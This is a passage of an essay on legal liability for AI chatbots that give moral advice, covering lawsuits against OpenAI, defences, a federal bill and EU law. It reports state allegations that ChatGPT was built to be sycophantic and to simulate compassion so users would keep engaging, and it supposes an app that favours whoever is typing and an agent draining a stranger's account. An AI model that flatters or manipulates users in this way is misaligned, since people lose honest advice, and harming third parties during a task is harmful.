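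Many other suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four complaints against OpenAI in California on 14 October 2026, on top of the dozen they had already filed there. California's courts have grouped many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, and the organisation expects the new ones to join it. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to them.

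The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on the same day. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, and that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

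These suits matter for moral advice because they mainly target what OpenAI told the public. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the central allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. A parallel allegation is that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged.

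A state can often seek penalties for misleading consumers without proving that any particular customer was injured. A firm could face such a claim if it advertised its advice app as impartial after its own tests had shown that the app sided with whoever was using it. The test logs would be evidence that the advertising was false.

The states also have more money and bargaining power than most private plaintiffs. Their suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But only eight states took part in the October action against OpenAI, while 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and Texas also sued in October.

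### Misuse, duty and free speech

In its answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI blamed the boy's death in part on his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse can be a defence when a user defeats a safeguard in a way nobody could have expected. It is a much weaker defence for a company whose product is meant to give moral advice, since a man who asks such an app about his brother's loan is using it as intended. The number of good answers is also weak evidence that a product is safe, because one that directs someone to help 100 times can still be dangerous if it sometimes does the opposite.

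Companies can also argue that they had no duty to protect users from bad advice. American courts have often accepted this argument from publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The judge in *Garcia*, however, accepted that by releasing its app, Character.AI could have created a foreseeable risk that it had a duty to guard against.

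A chatbot company can't check every statement either, but it has far more control over its product than the publisher had over the book. A duty is therefore more reasonable for the company, although a court might still limit it to physical danger and exclude poor judgement about family quarrels.

The free-speech defence relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech that its users had a right to receive. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

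If another court does treat chatbot output as speech, the defence could be stronger for moral advice than for most other answers, because a chatbot's judgment about whether a man wronged his brother is an opinion. A court order telling a company which moral judgments its chatbot must give would raise constitutional problems, but an order to stop falsely advertising an app as impartial would not, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

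### A federal proposal

Congress could reduce this uncertainty with a federal rule. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, and it would not override stronger state laws.

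Its liability rule seems to fit AI agents better than chatbots that give advice. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account while carrying out a task, the agent has clearly acted and the stranger is a third party. When a chatbot gives a user bad moral advice, the injured person may be the user rather than a third party. The brother who missed his rent is a third party, but the man stopped the payments, not the model. The rule would help the brother only if a court counted advice as an action.

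### Most inconsistency causes no damage the law counts

If 3% of a million EU users get a verdict that different wording would have reversed, that is 30,000 people. Most will ignore the advice or follow it without serious consequence. Some will lose money or fall out with a relative. If one in a thousand of the 30,000 develops a diagnosed psychological injury as a result, 30 people could have a claim under the product liability directive, and each would still have to prove it. The other 29,970 would have no claim under it unless they had suffered another kind of damage it covers, such as property damage.

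The law has some good reasons for this. Almost everyone gives bad advice at some point, and courts could not handle a claim for every hurt feeling or broken friendship. They would also struggle to put a price on an apology that a man didn't make because a chatbot had told him he was right. But the law therefore lets a company give many arbitrary verdicts and owe nothing, even if it knew about the problem and could have reduced it cheaply.

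The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, including those based on carelessness or a broken contract. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. The EU has since dropped the proposal, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing it back. One Green member argued that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative". Unlike an exploding charger, a contradictory verdict usually leaves no visible damage. Easier proof would help only the few people who have suffered a recognised loss.

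Contract law offers the rest a modest remedy. Under EU rules on digital content, an app has to match the seller's description of it. If a firm sold its app as impartial but its answers favour whoever is typing, a customer can demand that the firm fix it. If the firm doesn't, she can ask for a price reduction or, if the fault is serious enough, cancel and get money back. Few people would go to court over a subscription of a few euros a month, but EU law also allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many customers, and they could pay for the repeated tests that no single user would run.
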